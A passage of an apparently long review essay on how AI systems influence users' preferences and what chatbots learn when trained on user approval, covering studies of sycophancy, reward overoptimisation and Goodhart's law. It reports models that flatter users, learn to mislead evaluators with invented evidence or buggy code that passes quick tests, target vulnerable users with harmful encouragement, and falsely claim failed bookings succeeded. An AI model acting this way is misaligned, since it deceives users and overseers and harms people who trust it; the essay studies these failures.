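Bob's case suggests keeping the horizon short, so that the system can't collect the later rewards. Theorem 1 gives this idea some support. It covers a person with two possible reward functions in a deterministic world, where one action permanently changes the person from the first reward function to the second. If the system could get a higher long-run average score from the changed person than it could ever get from the unchanged one, then for any long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person.

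This is because the system loses points once, when it makes the change, and gains from it at every later step. If the change loses 1,000 points and adds one point per step, it is worth making when more than 1,000 steps remain. (Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to him, but the arithmetic is similar.) The theorem doesn't imply that the change is bad, because someone who learns to love opera could meet the same conditions. It also doesn't imply that a real system will find the best policy. Experiments have to test that, including those that train language models on simulated users.

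A shorter horizon can limit a system's influence on users' preferences. A system can't learn a form of influence that takes twenty steps if its training covers only ten, and the forms it can learn may not have time to gain more reward than they sacrifice. But a short horizon also leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait gets a click now and leaves the user disillusioned later, so it is the best choice for a recommender that optimises only the next step but a bad one over a longer horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Yet a recommender with a horizon long enough to avoid clickbait might also learn how to form a habit in its users.

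The incentive to influence people can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one artificial example, leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Over five steps influence earns 4 points in total, which is less than the 5 from leaving the person alone. Over six it earns 10, which is more than 6, and it stays ahead until the sixteenth step, when its total is 15 against 16. Lengthening the horizon from five steps to ten would therefore create the incentive, and lengthening it further to twenty would remove it. Developers can't tell which effect a change of horizon will have without knowing how people's preferences respond.

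### Eight objectives

Since no horizon is safe in general, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in who does the scoring.

| Objective | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, as the person scores it at the time | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist from the third step |
| Final reward | The whole course of events, as the person scores it at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so changing Bob pays even over a single step |
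| Initial reward | The whole course, as the person would have scored it at the start | Can lock people in, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | Each step, as scored by the person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time scores, but only for policies that leave people's preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Excludes good influence along with bad, and often leaves little to do |
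| Myopic reward | The next step only, as the person scores it now | Serves clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Everything, as scored by one version of the person whom the designer considers the right one | Somebody has to choose the version, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Policies that every version of the person the system could bring about likes at least as much as inaction, with no further gain possible for one version except at another's expense | Often permits only inaction |

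Several of these roughly resemble existing practice. A recommender trained on clicks comes close to real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Ordinary RLHF is more like final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. If the flattering reply convinces the person who has quarrelled with a friend that they did nothing wrong, they already believe this when they rate it. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a form of privileged reward.

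Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), allows influence as long as no version of the person objects to the overall result. It protects Bob, because each conspiracy theory would leave his original self 110 points worse off than doing nothing. But it selects inaction in four of their five worked examples. In the fifth, it lets a system raise a man's anxiety about dehydration so that he drinks more water, and Carroll and colleagues find it hard to judge whether that is desirable.

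Another example suggests why no formula of this kind will always give the right answer. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being nudged at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has energy, she scores them at +100 and −100 respectively. Bob's scores are the same. Anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the other system should leave Bob alone is relying on something other than the scores, so no rule that uses only the scores can give the answer they want in both cases.

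Bob's and Diana's cases surely seem different partly because Bob has acquired false beliefs and Diana has had some exercise, which the description leaves out. A fuller model would include this difference, and Carroll and colleagues accept that more information could separate the cases. But they doubt that developers could collect everything relevant for a system that talks to people about any subject. Even with the information, developers would need a view about which changes are acceptable, and the philosophical tests for distorted preferences had the same difficulty.

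### Are the examples fair?

Carroll and colleagues chose Bob's scores, and other scores would give other results. If the original Bob scored his first conspiracy theory at −1,000, influencing him would not raise the total score over three steps or even ten. They reply that a person might plausibly report scores like Bob's, and that one plausible case is enough to show that an objective can fail. This is a fair answer to the claim that real-time reward is always safe, but it doesn't show how often real systems face such scores.

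A more ambitious defence of real-time reward is that Bob should express his dislike in proportion to what is at stake. To prevent the change over 100 steps, he would have to score the first conspiracy theory below −8,900. But if Bob may make his scores more extreme to get his way, so may the conspiracy theorist he would become, and neither has a reason to stop. Both versions of Bob would have to report honestly on a common scale, and it is unclear how anyone could check that they had.

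A hedonist might claim to have such a scale. If +100 measured how good Bob feels, adding up the scores would be close to Bentham's method, and a hedonist should accept that becoming a conspiracy theorist is good for Bob, setting aside its later effects on him. On that reading, real-time reward is more defensible than Carroll and colleagues' discussion of Bob suggests. But clicks and thumbs-ups don't measure feelings on such a scale. And a desire theorist has no reason to give the conspiracy theorist's desires more weight just because they are easier to satisfy.

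Defining inaction is a bigger problem. A recommender has to show something, and in the clickbait example Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. A person the system leaves alone will still hear from advertisers, relatives and other AI systems. Jayamma's acceptance of low pay developed without any AI, so leaving people's preferences to develop naturally is hardly neutral. Carroll and colleagues answer that a baseline is still useful for analysis, and that developers should be more careful where they can't define one. That helps little with ParetoUD, which a developer can't apply until someone has defined inaction. The arithmetic for Bob still holds, because it only compares two things the system can do.

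People also help one another without any theory of whose preferences should count. Alice might ask her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tell it to ignore that and order her a burger. A sensible friend might remind her of her earlier request and then let her decide. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from this, since it suggests that a system could behave acceptably without being optimal by any formula. But Alice's friend isn't trying to maximise anything, and has learned from a lifetime of other people's reactions what counts as pushing too hard. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might find it easier to soothe her worries about her health than to keep encouraging her to eat well. Human friendship is therefore a better reason to avoid maximising a single score than to stop worrying about influence.

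### Evidence that AI changes what people want

This matters much in practice only if AI systems can change people's preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (August 2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues reported a 28-day randomised trial that they ran with OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day, and were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, they said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick both AI and people.

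| Topic of the daily chats | Would choose AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% before, 43.2% after | 82.6% before, 72.3% after |
| Open | 24.9% before, 34.4% after | 80.5% before, 75.1% after |
| Non-personal | 20.2% before, 19.0% after | 83.1% before, 81.6% after |

The personal group also started out more favourable to AI than the non-personal group. After adjusting for this, Shi and colleagues found that the personal group's odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times those of the non-personal group. The share who would choose a person also fell clearly more in the personal group, while the fall in the open group could have been due to chance.

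Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is good evidence that personal conversations with a chatbot shift what people say they want. But everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial compares topics, not AI with no AI. The analysis covers 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, since many missed surveys or daily chats, and those who kept going may have been the ones who enjoyed it. The researchers also didn't track whether anyone actually confided less in friends.

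Participants whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose AI at the end. The researchers did not vary validation, so they can't tell whether it caused the shift. People who were already warming to the chatbot may have confided in it more and received more sympathy as a result.

Shi and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments in which 944 people described an emotional experience in a five-minute text chat. Participants first said whether they would rather talk to an AI or another person, and the researchers then assigned them one or the other regardless of their answer. Among those who talked to an AI, the overall share who preferred an AI to a human stranger barely rose, from about 68% before the chat to 70.1% after it. Among those who talked to a person, it fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap between the groups afterwards therefore came from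 people who became more willing to talk to a stranger after doing so. A short conversation with either kind of partner can shift preferences, and this experiment gives no reason to think that AI is especially good at shifting them.

The month-long trial is the stronger evidence of a shift towards AI, but it doesn't show that the shift was bad for anyone. Some participants may have learned that a chatbot was more useful than they had thought, as the women in Andhra Pradesh learned to value clean water. The trial also doesn't show an influence incentive, because nothing in it indicates that OpenAI's training rewarded the shift. It does show that the model could cause the shift, and a company that trained a chatbot to maximise time spent talking about personal matters would presumably benefit from it.

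Much of the evidence on recommender systems comes from simulations, in which researchers set the rules for how users' tastes change. In a 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues used simulated users to test whether a program could infer people's changing preferences from their histories. The same year, Farquhar and colleagues examined a proposal to train systems so that they have no direct incentive to change users' preferences. The proposal assumes that accidental changes will be fairly harmless, but that assumption failed in their simulated recommender. Such simulations can show that a safeguard fails under stated conditions. Whether recommenders in real use learn harmful long-term strategies is still an open question, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

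### Limits on how a system may change people

If systems will influence people anyway, developers could try to control the influence instead of eliminating it. In the workshop paper *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that ParetoUD would mostly recommend inaction. They think people form their preferences partly through interaction with tools and other people, so influence is normal and often welcome, as in education. They also divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and general values.

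Their system would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over time, but only by policies that meet five constraints:

- Inner coherence: the system must not create too much conflict between the layers, for instance by feeding a want that undermines a commitment.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end, the person must not seriously regret how things went.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences must stay within a set distance of where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
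- Epistemic integrity: the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences must not become less accurate.
- Empowerment: the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The third constraint has the most developed mathematics. If Δ(t) is the distance at time t between the preferences expected under the system's policy and those expected under the baseline, a policy must satisfy

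Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

where B is a total budget and δ a maximum at any one time. A shift of 2 units that lasts for ten steps uses up 20 units of the budget, so lasting changes cost more than brief ones. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change. In fact it caps how far the person can be from the baseline, and a system could use up the whole allowance in a single step. A limit on speed would have to compare Δ(t) with Δ(t − 1).

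The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an AI tutor, it might be a human tutor, which is more sensible than no teaching. But a developer who chooses a manipulative baseline will permit manipulation. Kanwal and Tran accept that inaction is an unsuitable baseline when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

These constraints can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's because they take account of beliefs as well as scores. Reflective endorsement alone would not protect Bob, since the conspiracy theorist he becomes is delighted with how things went, but epistemic integrity would protect him if the theories are false. Diana's trainer could pass both tests if it doesn't mislead her and she is later glad that it nudged her. Derek's assistant would fail if he were still a poet when asked whether he endorsed its influence. It might pass if it stopped encouraging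 him just before the end and he recovered his old ambition. Asking him at several points, an option Kanwal and Tran mention, would therefore be safer.

Kanwal and Tran did not test any of this in an experiment, and they leave others to choose the size of the limits, the baseline, and the measures of distance and regret. Most real cases will depend on those choices. A small enough budget would stop Diana's trainer from nudging her at all, while a large enough one would let a chatbot teach its users to prefer its company to their friends', as long as it told them nothing false and they didn't regret the change.

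## Whether users approve of chatbot answers that serve them badly

In the quarrel example, 73 of 100 judges preferred the flattering reply, but that number was an assumption. Researchers have measured how real people rate such replies and how the replies affect them. They have good evidence that people tend to approve of flattering answers, but weaker evidence that these answers are bad for them.

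### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Their count left out any of the models' replies that took no clear position.

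Human respondents endorsed the user's action in 39% of the requests for advice, and the models did so 48% more. The models sided with 51% of the Reddit posters and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The study's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero. If the 48% is also a gap in percentage points, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the requests for advice.

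The models rarely told users directly that they were right. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of someone who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship apart from money.

Reddit's voters may misjudge a quarrel, because they hear only the poster's side and have their own norms. But that side usually favours the poster, and the result held up when the researchers used the judgements of paid online workers instead. The models would have been right only if the voters had misjudged about half the posts. The exact rates are less certain. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* mentions research in which changing the pronouns or tone of such posts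 could reverse a model's advice. Newer models may also behave differently.

### What one flattering conversation does

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, where voters had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not, and read a reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that had been instructed either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the study that they steered people towards ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, partly to avoid distressing them.

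The table gives the estimated effect of a flattering reply, compared with a critical one, in points on seven-point scales.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style (804 people) | Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
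| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, flattery left people feeling about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. A warm tone made no clear difference to either. People trusted a reply less when the researchers said it came from an AI, but it influenced their view of the dispute just as much. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

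The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chats, willingness to repair the conflict averaged roughly 4.4 after flattery and 4.9 after criticism. If people who had talked to nobody would also have scored 4.4, the flattery had no effect and the criticism made people more willing to repair the conflict.

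A later experiment with 1,099 people gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one. The experiment measured different things from Cheng's, so both results could be right. The missing baseline also matters less to a developer choosing whether to reward the flattering reply or the frank one, because Cheng and colleagues tested much the same choice.

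It is harder to tell whether the flattering replies were mistaken. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and the critical chatbot criticised participants regardless, so it may have persuaded some blameless people to apologise. If most participants had behaved well, the flattering replies were usually accurate, and participants had good reason to rate them highly. The imagined disputes avoid this problem if the Reddit voters were right about those four cases, and people rated the flattering reply higher there too.

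The experiments measured participants' judgement and their goodwill towards others, which are not the same as their own welfare. Even a deserved apology, for example, may benefit the person who receives it more than the person who makes it. An objective-list theorist who values friendship and self-knowledge can count the result as a harm to the participants, but a hedonist would first want to know how they felt over the following weeks.

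### Thumbs-ups in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at the time for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, a chatbot could falsely tell her that the land is only scrub, pressure her to care less about wildlife, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

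A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers had Claude models rate mostly the potential for such harm, from none to severe. The most common severe risk was distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. This risk appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

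In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the overall average. This was true of all three kinds of risk and consistent across topics, so it doesn't seem to arise only because people rate personal chats more kindly than programming help.

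Some users had clearly come to harm, by their own account. They sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users gave fewer thumbs-ups than average to conversations in which they had acted against their values, but more than average to those in which the chatbot had led them to believe something false.

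We would expect this if ratings reflect harm only once the user notices it. But the method partly guarantees the result. The researchers often identified actions against a person's values from expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. They identified false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users.

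The study has other weaknesses. Claude's severity ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and "mild" is within one level of both "none" and "moderate". Each user's rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker one. A risky conversation that got a thumbs-up may also have done no harm.

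People who press the thumbs-up button are also not typical of all users, and may be more likely to press it when something has gone unusually well or badly. That limits what the figures show about everyone else. It doesn't affect the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, who asked every participant for a rating and still found that people preferred agreement. A developer who trains on thumbs-ups gets feedback only from those who press the button, so their preferences matter even if they are unusual.

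Conversation length can mislead in a similar way. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. The endorsement may have kept people talking, or people with stronger delusions may have both talked longer and drawn more endorsement.

### From intentions to actions

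People who tell a researcher that they won't apologise may apologise the next day. The letters in Cheng's study are closer to behaviour than ratings are, but those about imagined disputes had no real recipient. There is other evidence that people act on chatbots' advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites a trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. It also cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI justified badly. So people don't follow everything a chatbot says, but flattering advice usually comes with reasons that sound good to the person asking for it.

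Some of Claude's users sent messages they later regretted, which shows that at least some people act on a chatbot's advice against their own values. Sharma and colleagues found signs of such actions in only 0.018% of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, because many people who regret a message won't go back and tell the chatbot. These findings don't show how many people a flattering reply stops from apologising.

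### After weeks or months

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults, whom they randomly assigned to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be acting unwisely and uncritical support could do harm.

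The flattering chatbot was the most popular. People felt more understood by it, found it more helpful, felt better after each conversation and were more inclined to act on its advice. By the end, they were almost as willing to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family. This fits the shift towards AI that Shi and colleagues found in their trial with ChatGPT.

Their satisfaction with their real social lives was slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 for those with the neutral chatbot. A difference of this size would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. But they spent just as much time with other people, felt no less understood by them, and were no less humble about their own opinions. The three chatbots also did not differ in their effect on how good or bad people felt in general. The researchers had listed satisfaction with social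 life as exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

The trial gives reasonable evidence that people's approval of a chatbot can rise without any lasting improvement in how they feel, but much weaker evidence of harm. Cheng and colleagues found a larger effect after a single conversation, but they asked people about one particular dispute, whereas satisfaction with social life depends on all of a person's friends and relatives.

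Sharma and colleagues mention two other randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau's team, which also found little effect on well-being and no lasting benefit. People in Luettgau's trial readily followed the advice they got, so the lack of benefit can't simply mean that they ignored it.

The longest study followed users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, some of which act as friends or romantic partners. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used the chatbots most intensively at first were more likely to still be using them. Heavy users at the second survey tended to spend less time with others in person and to have lower well-being.

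The design can't show that the chatbots caused this. Zhang and colleagues took people's earlier well-being into account, so the result isn't just due to unhappy people starting out as heavy users. But they measured later use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so they couldn't tell which changed first. Someone whose relationship ended during the year might have become unhappy, then seen fewer people, and only then turned to a chatbot for company. Use at the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. The only link ran through continued use and was tiny. People one standard deviation above average in early use would be expected to have well-being 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower.

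About 63% of the original participants also dropped out, mostly because they had left the website used to recruit them. Heavier users and happier people were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully make up for losing so many people. The researchers also cite several studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness or helped people feel heard, so the effect may differ from person to person. None of this research on companions isolates the effect of flattery, and a companion could be frank instead.

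### Whether people know they are getting comfort

Some people may want sympathy from a chatbot and know that they are getting it. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels and choose one to keep talking to. The flattering one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

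A desire theorist may see nothing wrong with this choice, since people who want comfort can look for advice elsewhere. Also, nearly half the participants preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them.

But many people don't seem to realise they are getting comfort instead of a judgement. Participants in Cheng's study rated the flattering and critical chatbots as equally objective, according to Stanford University. In the experiment that varied the supposed author, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was more objective. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know that chatbots flatter them but not that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". People who choose comfort without knowing about these effects haven't agreed to them.

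The same question arises about people who want to be told what to do. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings of risky conversations could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. They note that deferring isn't harmful in itself, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. By their definition, it becomes harmful if it leaves the person with false beliefs, borrowed values or actions they don't stand behind. Someone who has been misled without noticing may give the same thumbs-up as someone who has deferred sensibly, so the rating alone can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

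### What a decisive study would measure

A better study would recruit people in the middle of a real quarrel and randomly assign them to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a frank one or none. Participants would rate the reply that night. The researchers would also hear the other person's side. Over the following months, they would find out whether anyone apologised and whether the two were still friends, and ask participants how they felt, how satisfied they were with their lives, and what they now thought of the advice. If the replies people liked best that night led to worse results on all these measures, hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists could agree that approval had misled the developer. If the measures disagreed, whether approval had misled the developer would depend on which theory of welfare is right.

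The study would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each. That comes to 400 per group for a difference of 0.2, and about 4,400 for a difference of 0.06, the benefit of leaving Facebook for six weeks. The three-week trial had about 340 people per group, so it could easily have missed an effect on mood that small. A study with four groups of about 4,400 would need nearly 18,000 people.

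## What models learn when trained on approval

Experiments on flattery compare a few kinds of reply, but training searches a huge number of possible replies for the ones that win the most approval. A signal can be fairly accurate for ordinary replies but much less accurate for the ones this search finds. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

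### Luck among the best-rated answers

Suppose the approval an answer receives, A, equals its benefit to the user, V, plus an error, X. Benefit and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Judges are therefore as likely to be too harsh as too generous. The variances of independent quantities add up, so approval has a variance of 2, and benefit accounts for half of it. The best estimate of an answer's benefit is then

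E(V | A = a) = a × 1/(1 + 1) = a/2

If an answer scores 4, its expected benefit is 2, and the other 2 points are luck. *How much do you believe your results* works through the same calculation for medical trials. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, its variance would be 9, and only a tenth of the score would be expected benefit.

In this simple case a developer should still choose the answer with the highest approval, because more approval always means more expected benefit. That can change if judges assess some kinds of answer less accurately than others. Suppose half of the answers are plain and half are eloquent, and the judges' errors have a standard deviation of 1 for plain answers and 3 for eloquent ones. A developer who sees only the scores should expect a benefit of 0.60 from an answer that scores 2, but only 0.53 from one that scores 4. The expected benefit falls because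 about 92% of the answers that score 4 are eloquent, and most of their score is probably due to the judges' error.

The shape of the error's distribution matters too. If benefit and error both follow bell curves, an answer that scores 10 most likely gets about 5 points from each, because two fairly large values are far more likely than one enormous value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* compares this with "heavy-tailed" quantities, whose extreme values are much less rare. In one example, the probability of a value x is proportional to exp(−√|x|). A score made up of 10 and 0 is then about 3.7 times as likely as one made up of 5 and 5, so a very high score usually comes almost entirely from benefit or almost entirely from error.

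*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that demanding ever higher scores can eventually return the expected benefit of the chosen answers to the average for all answers. This happens if the error is independent of benefit and has sufficiently heavier tails. If the error's tails are light enough and benefit has no upper limit, expected benefit keeps rising. The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails, because a model can greatly raise its average score by very occasionally giving an answer with an enormous score.

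Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models mostly looked light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring, but a reward model only predicts what judges will say, so the test could not measure the judges' own errors.

The "catastrophe" in these theorems only means that selection achieves nothing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish this weak form of the law from a strong form, in which pursuing the measure does harm. A system can easily do harm if it can create the error itself. Suppose a chatbot can write up to 100 words. Each word of advice adds one point to both benefit and approval, while each word of praise adds two points to approval and none to benefit. A chatbot that maximises approval will write 100 words of praise, scoring 200 for approval and 0 for benefit, whereas 100 words of advice would score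 100 for each.

A review posted with *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objects to treating error as independent noise, because clever manipulation would break the usual link between a judge's opinion and the truth, much as Yudkowsky's mannequins would break the link between smiles and happiness. Kwa and colleagues accept that error probably isn't independent in practice. Their theorems therefore give stronger evidence that random error alone can cause trouble than that approval is safe when error is light-tailed.

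### What more data can fix

Researchers have measured one part of this problem by using a large reward model in place of people. They train smaller reward models on its labels, optimise answers against one of the smaller models, and score the results with the large model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced this method for language models. In its experiments, the large model's scores rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued.

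Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data. They find that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is how far the chatbot may drift from its starting point. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so if K isn't the limit, the achievable gain rises by only about 41%. Letting the chatbot drift further than the data can support brings no further gain and may reduce it. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a model of 70 billion parameters as the judge and reward models of up to 4 billion.

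More data makes a reward model better at predicting verdicts, but it can't correct a preference for flattery in the verdicts themselves.

### Wrong answers that persuade

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes models better at convincing people of false claims. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

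| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by a model of general human preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Questions, rewarded by a model of people's judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programs, rewarded for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

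Training barely improved the models' correctness. When defending a wrong answer, the trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' quick tests but contained errors.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what this shows about ordinary training. They found that the code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482 before giving them to the question-answering model, so the model usually lacked the information needed to determine the right answer. The reward models weren't given the passages, so they could only reward arguments that sounded good.

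Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the first row of the table with a newer model, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Correctness rose substantially along with the reward. When they cut the passages again, correctness dropped, but the reward still did not rise at its expense. The original result may therefore also have depended on the older model. The team reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations.

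Wen's team replied that people with little time can't check long articles either, and that many companies cut texts to save computing power. That is a reasonable defence of keeping the passage from the judge, but a less convincing one for keeping it from the model being trained, which can't learn to be right if it never sees the facts. The programming result is stronger because the code cut only about 30% of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if flaws in the set-up explained most of the effect in that result.

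Together, the experiments suggest that training on approval improves accuracy when the model can find the right answer and the judge can recognise it, and improves persuasion when they can't. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received a perfect satisfaction rating. The model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading true statements on a marketplace benchmark.

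### Training on simulated users

Users rate answers to their own questions, while paid evaluators usually judge answers to someone else's. The chatbot also has some information about who its users are. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also generated these ratings, except in the setting on harmful advice, where GPT-4o-mini did.

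| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a wish to take drugs, steal or be violent | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
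| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model had already received safety training and at first behaved well in almost every case, but the harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training. This happened even though each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over up to ten exchanges did not produce much more harm, but Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to change the result.

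In the therapy setting, the researchers then had only some users reward harmful replies. Even when these were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so because treating the two groups differently earns more approval. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users approve only of harmful encouragement and the other 980 approve only of sound advice. A chatbot would earn 980 thumbs-ups by giving everyone sound advice, 20 by encouraging everyone, and all 1,000 if it could tell the groups apart and give each what it approves of.

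The descriptions of the vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when Williams and colleagues left these hints out, so the chatbot could learn from other differences between the two groups.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples throughout training reduced the harm only slightly, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer could easily have thought it had worked. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations that looked harmful before the chatbot learned from them often helped. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

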